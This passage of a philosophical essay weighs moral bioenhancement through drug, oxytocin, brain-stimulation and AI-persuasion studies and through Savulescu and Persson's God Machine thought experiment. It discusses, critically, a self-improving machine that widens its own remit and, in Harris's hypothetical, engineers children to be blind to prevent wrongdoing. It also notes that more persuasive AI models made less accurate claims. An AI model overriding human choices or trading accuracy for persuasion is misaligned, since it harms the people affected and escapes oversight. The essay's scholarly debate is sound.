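where κ, between 0 and 1, measures aversion to harm. Someone with κ = 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit. Setting ΔV to zero gives the price of one shock, κ/(1 − κ), which climbs steeply as κ approaches 1. Each person has one κ for shocks to himself and another for shocks to others.

Citalopram increased the amount of money people would give up to prevent a shock, by about the same proportion whether the shock was to themselves or to a stranger. On placebo, they gave up 1.26 times as much for a stranger as for themselves (44/35), compared with 1.22 times on citalopram (73/60). The drug made people weigh pain more heavily against money but left their concern for others relative to themselves roughly unchanged. This would help discourage people from hurting others for profit, but would do little to persuade someone to take a blow in a stranger's place.

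In a companion experiment with 86 people, Crockett and colleagues tested levodopa, which raises dopamine, another brain signalling chemical. People on placebo were more reluctant to shock a stranger than themselves, and levodopa removed most of that difference. People on levodopa gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment than people on placebo did. The effect was weaker than citalopram's and only just statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what a moral enhancer should do.

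In both citalopram experiments, the drug made people more averse to causing harm. The experiments used different tasks but came from the same group of researchers. In the later one, people made their choices when a single dose was at its peak, so it cannot show whether the effect would last. Siegel and Crockett mention a study in which people took citalopram for two weeks and then behaved less selfishly in a game of cooperation. As they point out, those people may have cared more about their partners or may only have expected them to cooperate more.

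### Oxytocin and one's own group

Oxytocin is a hormone best known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding. In 2005 a team that included the economist Ernst Fehr reported in *Nature* that men who sniffed it handed more money to strangers in a trust game, where the stranger may keep all of it. The result was encouraging to anyone who shared Savulescu and Persson's worry that billions of people cannot trust one another enough to stop overusing a common resource.

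Carsten De Dreu of the University of Amsterdam and his colleagues then found that oxytocin's benefits might extend mainly to a person's own group. *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (2010) reports three experiments linking the hormone to a pattern in which people make sacrifices for their own group and fight its rivals. *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011) describes five more, in which men took oxytocin or a placebo through the nose without knowing which.

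National Geographic's *No love for outsiders* describes the 2011 experiments on 280 Dutch men. Those given oxytocin were quicker to pair pleasant words with Dutch names than with German or Arab ones. In a test with 66 men, participants attributed complex emotions such as hope and embarrassment more readily to Dutch people than to Middle Eastern people, and oxytocin widened this gap. The men also faced trolley-style dilemmas in which the one person they could sacrifice had a Dutch, German or Arab name. The name made no difference to men on placebo. Oxytocin made the men much less willing to sacrifice the Dutchman, but no more willing to sacrifice the others.

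So oxytocin seems to add affection for insiders without adding much hostility to outsiders. A review of later work, *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, reaches the same conclusion. Outsiders may still get less help as a result. Suppose a man gives a compatriot's need a weight of 1 and a foreigner's a weight of 0.8, and can help only one of them. He will help the foreigner if the foreigner's need is more than 1.25 times as great. If an oxytocin spray raises the compatriot's weight to 1.2 and leaves the foreigner's at 0.8, the foreigner's need must be more than 1.5 times as great, so the man will turn away more foreigners even though he dislikes them no more than before.

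Loyalty of this kind can also make people less honest. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders*, a literature review, describes an experiment by Shalvi and colleagues in which 60 men predicted coin tosses and reported their own scores to earn a reward for their group. The men on oxytocin lied more. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* (2019), Zhang, Gross and colleagues had 480 men play an economic contest between attackers and defenders. Oxytocin reduced spending on attacks but made the attacks better coordinated.

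By 2015, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to reproduce the original finding that oxytocin increased trust in the trust game. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) twice repeated a different experiment, which measured trust by whether people sealed an envelope containing private information. They ruled out the large effect that an earlier study had found.

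Fehr, Declerck, Boone and others ran a much larger test, reported in *Oxytocin and Trust*, and registered their hypothesis in advance. They recruited 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some met the other players before the game, and others stayed in private cubicles. The researchers expected oxytocin to increase trust among the men who had met, but it did not. It appeared to increase trust only among men who were distrustful to begin with and who played anonymously. The researchers had not predicted this, and warned readers to treat it with caution.

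Kroll and colleagues then tested 211 people, pooled their data with those of 321 from the earlier experiment, and found no meaningful effect, regardless of how trusting people were beforehand. But in August 2026 Fehr's team published a new test confined to 359 distrustful men, with the hypothesis fixed in advance. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* reports that men given oxytocin handed over about 15% more money than those given a placebo. This is the best evidence yet that the spray works on anyone, because the researchers designed the study to test this group. Another team should still repeat it, because many earlier claims that oxytocin works only in certain people have failed on retesting, and nobody knows whether the result holds for women.

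Taken at face value, the result does not support treating everybody. Some people may even react in the opposite way. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, reports a study in which a dose of oxytocin increased donations among adults with more difficult childhoods.

The failures to replicate the trust findings are also a reason for caution about De Dreu's results. His five experiments averaged only 56 men each, 280 in total, and small studies in this field have often produced misleading results.

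### Electric currents

Researchers can also pass a weak current through the scalp to make the brain cells underneath more or less active. In *Stimulation of the Prefrontal Cortex Reduces Intentions to Commit Aggression*, Olivia Choy, Adrian Raine and Roy Hamilton (2018) gave 81 healthy adults one session of real or sham stimulation over the front of the brain, a region involved in self-control. The next day, those who had received the real current said they would be less likely than the sham group did to commit a physical or sexual assault described in a story. But in a behavioural test of aggression, they stuck no fewer pins than the sham group into a doll representing someone close to them.

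In a 2026 experiment on altruism, Jie Hu, Christian Ruff and colleagues used alternating current to synchronize the rhythms of a frontal and a parietal brain area while 44 people divided money between themselves and a partner. People became slightly more generous during the stimulation. This is a change in conduct, which is more than Choy and colleagues found, but the sums were small and it remains unclear whether people would be kinder after the stimulation ended.

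### Persuasion by AI

Conversation is a much older way of changing people, and AI models have become good at it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues, 707 in all, with 19 models. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Among participants contacted again after a month, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained.

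Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, got a more lasting result by more honest means. Each of their 2,190 participants explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a model answered with evidence tailored to those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later.

Two months is far longer than a dose of citalopram lasts. But these experiments measured what people said they believed, and someone who moves 16 points on a housing policy may still vote the same way. The former conspiracy theorists said they would be more willing to argue with other believers, but it is easier to state that intention than to act on it.

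Neither experiment was meant to make anyone morally better. If Harris is right about the causes of racism, a superintelligence could still do a lot of good by patiently explaining the facts. But Persson and Savulescu doubt that realising racism is false would "wash away all xenophobic reactions". A person can accept that racism is false and still cross the street to avoid someone of another race.

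### The precision problem

Harris has another objection to drugs, which would apply even if they were much stronger. A man might hate both foreigners and people who torture children. The first hatred is vicious and the second is part of a decent character, but both are strong aversions and may well depend on much of the same machinery in the brain. A drug can turn that machinery up or down, but its effect doesn't depend on whom the man hates. A dose that weakens his hatred of foreigners is therefore likely to weaken his hatred of torturers too, and a dose that strengthens his revulsion at cruelty may also strengthen his bigotry.

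Harris takes part of this from the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued that strong aversions can be essential to attitudes people value. Someone who felt no aversion to a person who had deliberately murdered his family would seem to lack something that morality needs. Harris calls this a "baby and bathwater" problem. He says he would welcome a treatment precise enough to solve it, but fears that nobody will ever have one.

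With Sarah Chan, he has applied the point to citalopram. They ask whether Jasper Schuringa would have tackled the bomber on his flight if he had been averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation*, a defence of research on enhancement, replies that the experiments were about harming innocent people in cases where there is often no agreed answer. It adds that the other passengers did not think it wrong to overpower the bomber and were simply afraid. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it may not do much to strengthen the case for the drug. If citalopram works by making people hold back from anything unpleasant, as Siegel and Crockett suggest, it could make a frightened passenger even slower to leave his seat.

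Persson and Savulescu reply to Harris that a moral life requires neither low empathy nor a high level of physical aggression. They grant that some anger is necessary, because it may take anger to make offenders change their ways, but it should be proportionate to the offence and directed only at people who deserve it. They therefore aim to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which would keep the remaining anger within these limits. Harris had worried that a treatment for racism might weaken family ties. Persson and Savulescu answer that stronger altruism and justice would weaken these ties only where they lead to nepotism, and that such weakening would be welcome.

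This is a good description of a virtuous person, but it assumes that someone can strengthen the sense of justice. That might be awkward, because in the ultimatum game the same drug that made people more reluctant to harm others also made them less willing to punish unfairness. In a separate brain-imaging study, lowering serotonin weakened the brain's response to fair offers and strengthened its response to retaliation. Serotonin may therefore help people like fairness while reducing their urge to enforce it. Persson and Savulescu would presumably want to strengthen both in a world of polluters and free riders.

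Persson and Savulescu's own example of a successful treatment, hormonal castration, is also imprecise. It lowers paedophiles' sex drive and so the risk that they will abuse children, and Persson and Savulescu doubt that any cognitive method works as well. But it also prevents them from enjoying sex with anyone. Persson and Savulescu would prefer a treatment that directed paedophiles' desires towards adults, but nobody has invented one.

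An imprecise treatment might still be worth having. In an invented example, 1,100 assaults begin in a city each year and bystanders stop 100 of them by force, so 1,000 go ahead. A drug halves the number of assaults that begin, to 550, but also halves each bystander's readiness to step in, so bystanders stop 25 instead of 50. Now 525 assaults go ahead. That is 25 more than if the drug had not affected bystanders, but the city is still far better off than before. Harris's objection has more force where a few people's aggression protects a great many others, as Schuringa's did, or where would-be attackers notice that nobody fights back any more.

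Arguments can be more selective than drugs because they can address one belief without affecting others. For example, a conversation with a language model can rebut a false rumour about a man's Arab neighbours without defending torturers. Drugs may change feelings that arguments cannot, but nobody has yet found a way to change those feelings as selectively as an argument can address a belief.

### What a superintelligence would have to add

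To do better than this, a superintelligence would first have to know which motive it was changing. In discussing precise control of the brain, Fekete (2026) points out in *Yes, we can! But should we?* that two brain states count as the same in a model if the model's measurements don't differ between them. Two patterns of activity may produce the same score on a memory test even though one accompanies delight and the other dread. The shock experiment has this limitation too. Someone who refuses out of compassion to shock a stranger for money makes the same choice as someone who refuses because the procedure makes him nervous. On Douglas's definition, which depends on motives, only the first might have improved.

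The machine could also go wrong because of the measure it uses. Fekete imagines a device that is rewarded for reducing the distress people report, and notes that it might relieve the distress or might just make people less inclined to mention it. Similarly, a machine that tracked expressions of hatred could teach people to keep their hatred quiet.

Making a change last is harder than producing it once. The machine could repeat the dose indefinitely or alter the brain permanently. Either way, it would have to keep checking the effects because, as Fekete explains, intervening in a brain can change the relationships from which the machine learned to interpret it. People can stop taking a drug if it turns out to dull their sense of injustice, but they may be unable to reverse a permanent change to the brain.

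Establishing safety would require far more evidence. If researchers treat a group of people and none suffers a particular harm, then by a common rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate of that harm is about 3 divided by the number treated. For 89 people, that is about 1 in 30, even if all of them took the drug. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to treat about 30,000 people without a single case. At that rate, treating eight billion people would injure 800,000. A superintelligence might need fewer trials if it could simulate brains accurately, but it would first have to establish that its simulations were right about harms no one had yet seen.

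People's circumstances also matter, because a treatment that looks safe in one setting might not be safe in another. Fekete recalls experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains. Some rats neglected their food when food and stimulation were available only in short daily sessions, but not when both were always available.

Volunteers in a trial go home to people who have not changed, but if a whole population were treated, everyone would be dealing with altered people and adjusting to them. Douglas's fisherman Jim, for example, breaks the quota once he can count on Jack to keep it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a powerful system trained on past behaviour will mispredict a society that is responding to the system itself. A superintelligence might foresee such reactions better than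 people can, but an experiment on a few hundred volunteers would not include them.

The treatment would also have to work on the people who least resemble those volunteers. If citalopram really has almost no effect on people with little empathy, it would fail to change many of the people whom Persson and Savulescu most want to change. It could then be given to nearly everyone without reducing the risk of catastrophe, like the voluntary scheme that the eight dangerous people decline.

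## The God Machine, a computer that prevents grave wrongdoing

Savulescu and Persson's God Machine would work even on people whom no drug could make kinder, because it would prevent grave wrongdoing without improving anyone's character. A callous man would remain callous, and the machine would intervene only when he decided to kill.

Savulescu and Persson introduced the machine in 2012 in *The Monist* and reissued the paper in Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού* (Savulescu and Persson, 2018). They doubt that anyone will build it in the foreseeable future, if ever. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) explain that they want to find out whether anything could rationally justify most people's horror at the idea. People generally approve when the police stop a terrorist before he acts, and the machine would do the same very effectively.

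### How the machine works

The story is set in 2050. Scientists have learned to alter the genes of human embryos so that individual neurons emit an electromagnetic "signature" when active and respond to invisible light of the same frequency. This is an imaginary extension of optogenetics, a real technique for controlling genetically altered neurons with light. A worldwide network has replaced mobile phones and picks up the signatures. In *The God Machine*, Pastwa describes this network as optical and omnipresent. It sends the signatures to a computer that teaches and improves itself, and works out what every person thinks, believes, wants and intends.

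Suppose a man intends to murder his business partner. Once it becomes inevitable that he will go through with it, the machine alters his mental state within nanoseconds and he "changes his mind". He doesn't notice any interference. He feels a revulsion at killing an innocent person and credits his moral education.

In the story, optogenetics takes off in 2020 and scientists alter only embryos, so in 2050 the machine could not read anyone much over thirty. Its speed is also impossible for a worldwide network. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a computer that had to respond within a few nanoseconds would need to be in the same room. The speed problem does not defeat the argument, because neurons work on a scale of thousandths of a second and a far slower machine could still respond in time.

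The machine ignores small wrongs such as minor lies and infidelity. It acts only when someone is about to harm a sentient being's interests beyond a certain threshold. People in the story disagreed about whether it should also stop adultery and cheating in exams, and the machine itself decided to prevent only acts that would have led to prison, after which the prisons closed. These two limits could give different results. Because pigs are sentient, a machine that followed the first limit might stop slaughterhouse workers, even though no court would imprison them for their work.

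By 2050 the machine seldom has to act, because biomedical and other methods have made people more altruistic and just. People know that it exists but not how often it intervenes. Some, the "freedom lovers", dislike the idea of interference so much that they take extra courses, including advanced cognitive behavioural therapy, to rid themselves of every bad intention so that the machine has no reason to intervene.

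The law forbids murder, but people can still break it and face the punishment. In a passage that Specker and colleagues quote, Savulescu and Persson write that the machine makes serious crime "strictly impossible". They consider this better than imprisonment for the would-be murderer too, since he never kills anyone and keeps his liberty in everything else.

### The 2016 version

When Persson and Savulescu returned to the machine in 2016, they described it somewhat differently.

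| | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Once someone intends to commit murder and is certain to do it | When someone is about to decide, or just afterwards |
| What happens to the person | He changes his mind | He changes his mind or forgets the whole thing |
| What it prevents | Acts that would lead to prison | Grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape |
| What it leaves alone | Minor lies, infidelity | Petty theft, tax evasion |
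| Who sets the limits | The machine | Possibly an elected assembly, within fixed bounds |

The change in timing matters most. If the machine waits until a murder is inevitable, it never interferes with someone who would have stopped himself, but it may have to wait until the attacker has drawn a knife. In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young (2020) considers how the intended victim would experience this. Knowing about the machine, he might be no more frightened than someone watching a horror film. But he would presumably learn that the other person wanted to murder him, which would change their relationship. Young suggests that intervening earlier might be better for this reason. The machine would then act on people who had not yet decided whether to kill, though, and some of them would have decided against it on their own.

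The lists of forbidden acts also conflict. Many countries imprison people for theft and tax evasion, so the 2012 machine would prevent some acts that the 2016 machine permits. The 2016 machine's narrower list would not empty the prisons, because many prisoners are held for much lesser offences than murder, torture or rape. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), 11.6 million people were in detention in 2024, and courts had not yet sentenced nearly a third of them.

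Persson and Savulescu add that we can imagine the machine also preventing such acts when they are unintentional. This would require a different mechanism, because a driver who kills a child while reading a text message has made no decision to kill that the machine could change. It would have to foresee the accident and direct his attention back to the road.

### Why its inventors do not call it moral enhancement

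Persson and Savulescu understand moral enhancement as strengthening a person's motivation to do what is right. They deny that the machine is a moral enhancement because it removes people's ability to do certain wrongs without changing their motivation. They present it as a safety net for a world in which moral enhancement has not worked well enough.

Harris accuses Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves. In 2008 they wrote of a moral enhancement large enough to "ensure" that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction, and the God Machine offers that guarantee. In Harris's view, they first wanted moral enhancement to make certain acts impossible, and now deny that a device which does so is moral enhancement.

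Part of his attack rests on a misreading. He reports that they "espouse" the God Machine, but the sentence he quotes is about moral bioenhancement. They can also consistently recommend bioenhancement for improving people's motives and admire the God Machine for preventing crime, just as someone might favour both driving lessons and speed limiters.

Harris has nevertheless found a gap in Persson and Savulescu's case. Only the machine could prevent catastrophe with the near-certainty their argument requires, and by their own account it is not a moral enhancement. In 2016 they claim only that moral bioenhancement "may be necessary" to avert disaster. This is easier to defend than their earlier claims, but it is a weaker reason for making treatment compulsory.

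### Can a machine delete an intention?

Young questions whether the machine is intelligible, given established views about how beliefs, desires and intentions are connected. On a common view, a desire leads to an intention, which leads to an act. For example, a man wants his uncle's money, believes he will inherit it if his uncle dies, and so intends to kill him.

Suppose the machine removes this intention and nothing else. The man still wants the money and still believes killing his uncle is the way to get it, so he may well form the same intention a minute later. The machine could keep removing it, but someone who repeatedly decided to commit the same murder, and dropped the plan every time, would probably notice that something odd was happening to him.

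The machine could remove the desire or the belief instead. If the man stopped wanting money, he might also stop going to work. If he stopped believing that he was his uncle's heir, the machine would have to deceive him again whenever a lawyer mentioned the will. If the machine made him forget the plan, as the 2016 machine can, he might form it again, because his uncle would still be rich.

The machine is still intelligible. People often want something and see how they could get it, but have no intention of doing so because something else weighs against it. For example, someone may want a rich uncle's money and see that killing him would bring an inheritance, yet have no intention of killing him. The machine could therefore leave the man's greed and beliefs alone and add a counterweight. This seems to be what happens in the 2012 story, in which the would-be murderer feels a revulsion at killing.

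But revulsion at killing innocent people is a moral motive. If it lasts, the man has better motives than before, so the machine has morally enhanced him on Douglas's definition. If it fades within an hour, he may intend to kill again. The machine would therefore have to either keep intervening with anyone who has a lasting reason to kill or change that person's motives. The man outside the bar is an easier case because his rage may pass in ten minutes, so one brief intervention might be enough.

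Young also argues that nobody under the machine could properly earn praise for refraining from a grossly immoral act. People who refrain in the actual world deserve some credit because they know they could have done otherwise, whereas people under the machine would know they couldn't. Persson and Savulescu think a person still deserves credit if the machine stayed idle and she acted for her own reasons, as in a Frankfurt case, but she cannot know whether it stayed idle. If 100 people come close to murder and draw back, 30 unaided and 70 because the machine intervened, all 100 will remember a change of heart, and none can be more than 30% confident that it was their own.

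This may not be a great loss. Few people expect praise for not committing murder, and under the machine they could still earn it by being honest or generous when they could have chosen not to be. The loss would become serious if the machine also prevented lesser wrongs.

Young also questions the freedom lovers' reason for enrolling on the courses and considers Savulescu and Persson's idea of "complete freedom" too stringent. The freedom lovers want to remain free to do anything, including murder, and they try to protect this freedom by making sure they never want to do what the machine would prevent. It is doubtful that they succeed, since the machine would still stop them if their good intentions failed.

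### Whether its remit would grow

Young also objects that the machine would start society down a slippery slope. The 2012 design is especially open to this objection because it ties the machine's limits to imprisonment, so whoever writes the criminal law would control what people are able to decide. Some governments imprison people for adultery, leaving a religion or insulting the ruler. The machine would make these acts impossible in such countries, and there would be no trials or prisoners to embarrass the government into changing the law.

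The 2016 design replaces this rule with a list of acts. Some would always be forbidden and others always permitted, but Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine might come to prevent more of the borderline acts in between. They write that the case for preventing one of these acts would grow stronger if people began committing it frequently. The machine could eventually come to prevent much less serious wrongs. Once murder and rape had disappeared, serious assault might be the worst thing people still did to one another. If the machine then prevented serious assault, some lesser wrong would become the worst, and so on.

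Their reasoning does limit what the machine should prevent. They hold that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse. Suppose each interference counts as 5 units of harm. The machine should then prevent a beating that does 50 units of harm but not a theft that does 2, however many beatings it has already prevented. This limit depends on the 5 staying fixed. People who had lived comfortably with the machine for a generation might come to think that an interference they never noticed did no harm at all, and even lowering the figure to 1 would let the machine prevent the theft.

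Harris doubts that anyone could limit the machine to a list of wrongs to prevent, because it would have to think for itself to do its job. He imagines it concluding that people do wrong because their eyes and bodies tempt them. In this scenario, it then engineers all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. The children would not know what they were missing, because they would never have experienced sight or sexual pleasure.

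Harris's example is far-fetched, but Savulescu and Persson's machine does improve itself and set its own threshold. Whether it could do what Harris fears depends on its goals. If its only goal were to reduce wrongdoing, blinding children might seem justified. A machine that also aimed to protect people's welfare would count the loss of sight as an enormous harm and reject the plan. The example is therefore a better argument against giving a powerful machine a narrow goal than against building a benevolent one. People with bad aims could still misuse a well-designed system, and *Better living through chemistry*, a reply to the 2012 paper, predicts that biomedical technology for shaping behaviour will do much more harm than good.

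### Privacy

To catch the few people who are about to do something terrible, the machine has to read everybody's mind all the time. Persson and Savulescu recognise that this might seem a gross violation of privacy, but they compare the machine with an omniscient God, who also knows what everyone is thinking. They say nobody complains that God violates their privacy. If people had a right to privacy, God would violate it simply by being omniscient, and so could not be perfectly good. They suggest there may be no such right, in which case the machine cannot violate it either.

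This should not trouble anyone who does not believe in such a God. An atheist can still hold that people have a right to privacy, and count it as another reason to think that no being is both omniscient and perfectly good. Some people do find the idea of an all-seeing God oppressive.

Believers can also answer that privacy is a right against other people and the things they build, because people may misuse what they find out. A husband who reads his wife's diary wrongs her, even if she believes God already knows every word of it.

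Unlike God, the machine could be misused. Its network would carry a record of everyone's thoughts and the light signals that change them, so a hacker might be able to read people's minds and perhaps alter them. Persson and Savulescu also consider whether the machine might malfunction and "wreak havoc on human lives". They reply that a God who allows the torture of children may be no more trustworthy, but this doesn't show that the machine would be safe.

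The best defence of the machine on privacy is that no human would need to see the thoughts it reads, and it would have no reason to gossip or blackmail anyone. If its builders could prevent everyone, including themselves, from seeing its records, a person's worst thoughts might be safer with the machine than with a friend.

### False alarms

Savulescu and Persson give no error rate for the machine, so the following figures are only illustrative. Suppose it monitors 8 billion people who each make 100 decisions a day, and that it mistakes a harmless decision for a gravely immoral one once in every billion. The number of false alarms is

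8,000,000,000 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 800 a day,

or about 290,000 a year.

The UN Statistics Division puts the global homicide rate for 2024 at 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, or about 415,000 deaths. This agrees with UNODC and UN Women's *Femicides in 2024* (2025), which reports that 83,000 women and girls were killed, about a fifth of the total. Even with this extraordinary accuracy, the machine would therefore wrongly alter about seven decisions for every ten homicides in the world.

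The count does not quite match the crimes the machine would prevent. *Intentional Homicide* (2026), a guide to the data from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), classes an unlawful killing as intentional if the killer meant to cause death or serious injury. If the man outside the bar means only to hurt his victim badly, a machine that watches for decisions to murder will not stop him, but if the victim dies, the death will still be counted. The count also leaves out rapes, torture and failed murder attempts, which the machine would prevent. The total is uncertain because many countries lack data for some years and UNODC fills the gaps with estimates.

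With those qualifications, the table shows how much depends on the error rate. The figures are for a machine that prevents one homicide with each correct intervention and does nothing else. The last column is for a case in which moral enhancement has already reduced homicides by 99%.

| False alarms | Decisions wrongly altered per year | Share of interventions that are mistakes, at today's homicide rate | The same share, with 99% fewer homicides |
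|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million decisions | 292 million | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 per billion | 292,000 | 41% | 99% |
| 1 per trillion | 292 | 0.07% | 7% |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the 2012 story, in which people have become so good that the machine rarely intervenes. Better motives would leave fewer murders to stop, but people would still make as many harmless decisions that the machine could misclassify. At one error per billion, it would still intervene 800 times a day, almost always against someone who had done nothing wrong.

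But a false alarm is usually much less serious than a murder. At the 2024 rate, a person who lives for 80 years has roughly a 1 in 245 chance of dying by homicide. At one error per billion, the same person would have about a 1 in 340 chance of ever suffering a false alarm, and might lose only a harmless plan. Many people would gladly accept that risk in exchange for protection from homicide.

They might be less willing if they knew that the errors would mainly affect them. A surgeon decides several times a week to cut into an unconscious person. A police officer may have to decide in a second whether to shoot. A woman with a violent husband may imagine killing him without intending to do it, or may have to fight him off. Their thoughts and decisions resemble a murderer's more than most people's do, so the machine would probably make far more mistakes about them than about the average person.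 If it stopped the surgeon halfway through an operation, the patient could die.

Less drastic methods can also save many of the same lives. The global homicide rate fell by 14% between 2015 and 2024, and the rate in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia is only 0.9 per 100,000 people. If the whole world matched that rate, there would be about 73,000 homicides a year instead of 415,000, with no need to read anyone's mind. The machine would then have far fewer killings left to prevent, but it would raise just as many false alarms.

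The builders could test the machine by letting it run for a year without intervening, recording every decision it would have changed, and then checking which ones ended in a killing. Once they let it intervene, this test would no longer work, because when no murder happened, they couldn't tell whether the machine had prevented one or nobody was ever going to commit one. They couldn't rely on complaints either, since a surgeon who put down her scalpel because of a false alarm would think she had simply changed her mind.

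## Whether people under such a machine would still choose freely

A surgeon who puts down her scalpel because of a false alarm has lost freedom of will in that decision, because she did not settle for herself what to do. This is so even though nobody is holding her arm and she may operate as usual tomorrow. Freedom of action is the ability to do what one has decided to do. A person's range of options is the variety of things they could decide on and carry out. A prisoner in a locked cell still has freedom of will, since he can decide to walk out, but he can't act on that decision and his options are few.

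In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) illustrates the difference with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex, a violent young man, undergoes the Ludovico technique, a form of conditioning that makes him sick whenever he begins to form a violent intention. The prison chaplain complains that Alex can no longer choose. Pugh disagrees, because Alex can still choose violence and only the nausea stops him from carrying it out. A technique that changed his emotions so that he never decided on violence would take away his freedom of will.

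| Intervention | Freedom of will | Freedom of action | Range of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison | Kept | Lost for most things outside the cell | Much smaller |
| Ludovico technique | Kept | Lost for violence | Slightly smaller |
| Revised Ludovico technique | Lost for violence | Useless for violence, since Alex never decides on it | Slightly smaller |
| A drug that weakens anger | Kept, with different influences on it | Kept | The same |
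| God Machine, while idle | The person decides unaided, but could not have carried through a decision to murder | Lost for murder | Slightly smaller |
| God Machine, when it intervenes | Lost for that decision | Lost for murder | Slightly smaller |

Harris has compared life under the God Machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu think it is more like accepting a system of laws, though they admit that the machine goes further because people can break laws. They are right about the range of options, since someone who can do anything except murder, torture and rape has nearly as many as before. But having many options does not guarantee free will. A hypnotist who controlled only how a woman voted would leave her almost all her options, but she would not be voting freely.

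### Frankfurt's counterexample

People often excuse themselves by saying that they had no choice. Such excuses seem to rest on the principle of alternate possibilities, the claim that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch because someone has brainwashed him, so it doesn't seem right to blame him.

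The principle looks more threatening when combined with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. If determinism is true and prevents everyone from doing otherwise, the principle implies that nobody is responsible for anything. Compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, used to accept the principle and argue that people could have done otherwise in some ordinary sense. For example, saying that a man could have left the party might mean only that he would have left if he had decided to.

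Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, rejected the principle itself. He imagines that a man named Jones decides to do something and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his own decision and acts only out of fear, he is not responsible for the act. But if he acts on his original decision and the threat plays no part, he is responsible, even though he would have given in to the threat if he had decided differently.

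A critic could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man named Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing and waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will do whatever is necessary to make him decide to do it, including manipulating his brain. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have decided otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him or withhold praise, because everything happened just as it would have without Black. Philosophers call this kind of example a Frankfurt case.

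Frankfurt proposes instead that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise. This still excuses Kurt, because the brainwashing explains the theft. In a footnote, Frankfurt says that anyone who dislikes the human manipulator can replace Black with "a machine programmed to do what Black does". The God Machine is such a machine, except that it monitors everyone.

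### The idle mechanism and the people it would stop

Harris calls the ability to choose wrongly the "freedom to fall", a phrase he takes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He holds that even God could not have made falling impossible and still left people free. Persson and Savulescu answer with a Frankfurt case. A woman weighs the reasons and decides to do what is right. Unknown to her, a "freaky mechanism" in her brain would have forced that decision if she had been about to choose wrongly, but she wasn't, so it stayed idle. She was not free to fall, but she decided for the same reasons as someone without the mechanism, and Persson and Savulescu conclude that she is just as responsible.

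Frankfurt's argument applies only to people who were never going to do wrong. In the earlier example of 100 people who came close to murder, the 30 who drew back unaided chose freely, on his view. The argument does not apply to the other 70, because the God Machine intervened to stop them.

Frankfurt's discussion of the panicking Jones suggests how to judge people the machine stops. Jones is not responsible for what he did out of terror, but he may be fully responsible for the decision he made before the threat. Likewise, a man whom the machine sends home from a bar is not responsible for going home, but he may be responsible for having decided to beat someone to death, depending on when the machine acts. The 2012 version acts only once he intends to kill, so he has already made a decision for which others could blame him. The 2016 version may act when he is only about to decide, in which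 case he has made no such decision.

Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that no mechanism could cause someone to perform an action he cannot avoid, because that is inconsistent with what it means to act. If she is right, the man outside the bar did not really change his mind, and the change happened to him, like a sneeze. But an addict who takes a drug out of an irresistible craving still seems to be acting.

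Persson and Savulescu do not need to claim that these people remain free. In *Enharrisment* (2016), they accept that the God Machine undermines freedom, but say that it might still be justified because freedom must be balanced against other values, such as well-being. Their case for altering would-be murderers therefore depends on the good it does for the people who would have been killed, and the Frankfurt case supports them only with regard to people the machine does not alter.

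### How the mechanism knows when to stay idle

The most serious standard objection to Frankfurt cases concerns how Black can tell what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker, Carl Ginet and others have responded with a dilemma.

If the sign guarantees the decision, then something has fixed the decision before Jones makes it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones can show the sign and still decide the other way, so he has an alternative. A counterexample to the principle requires that Jones be clearly responsible while having no alternative, and neither case meets that requirement.

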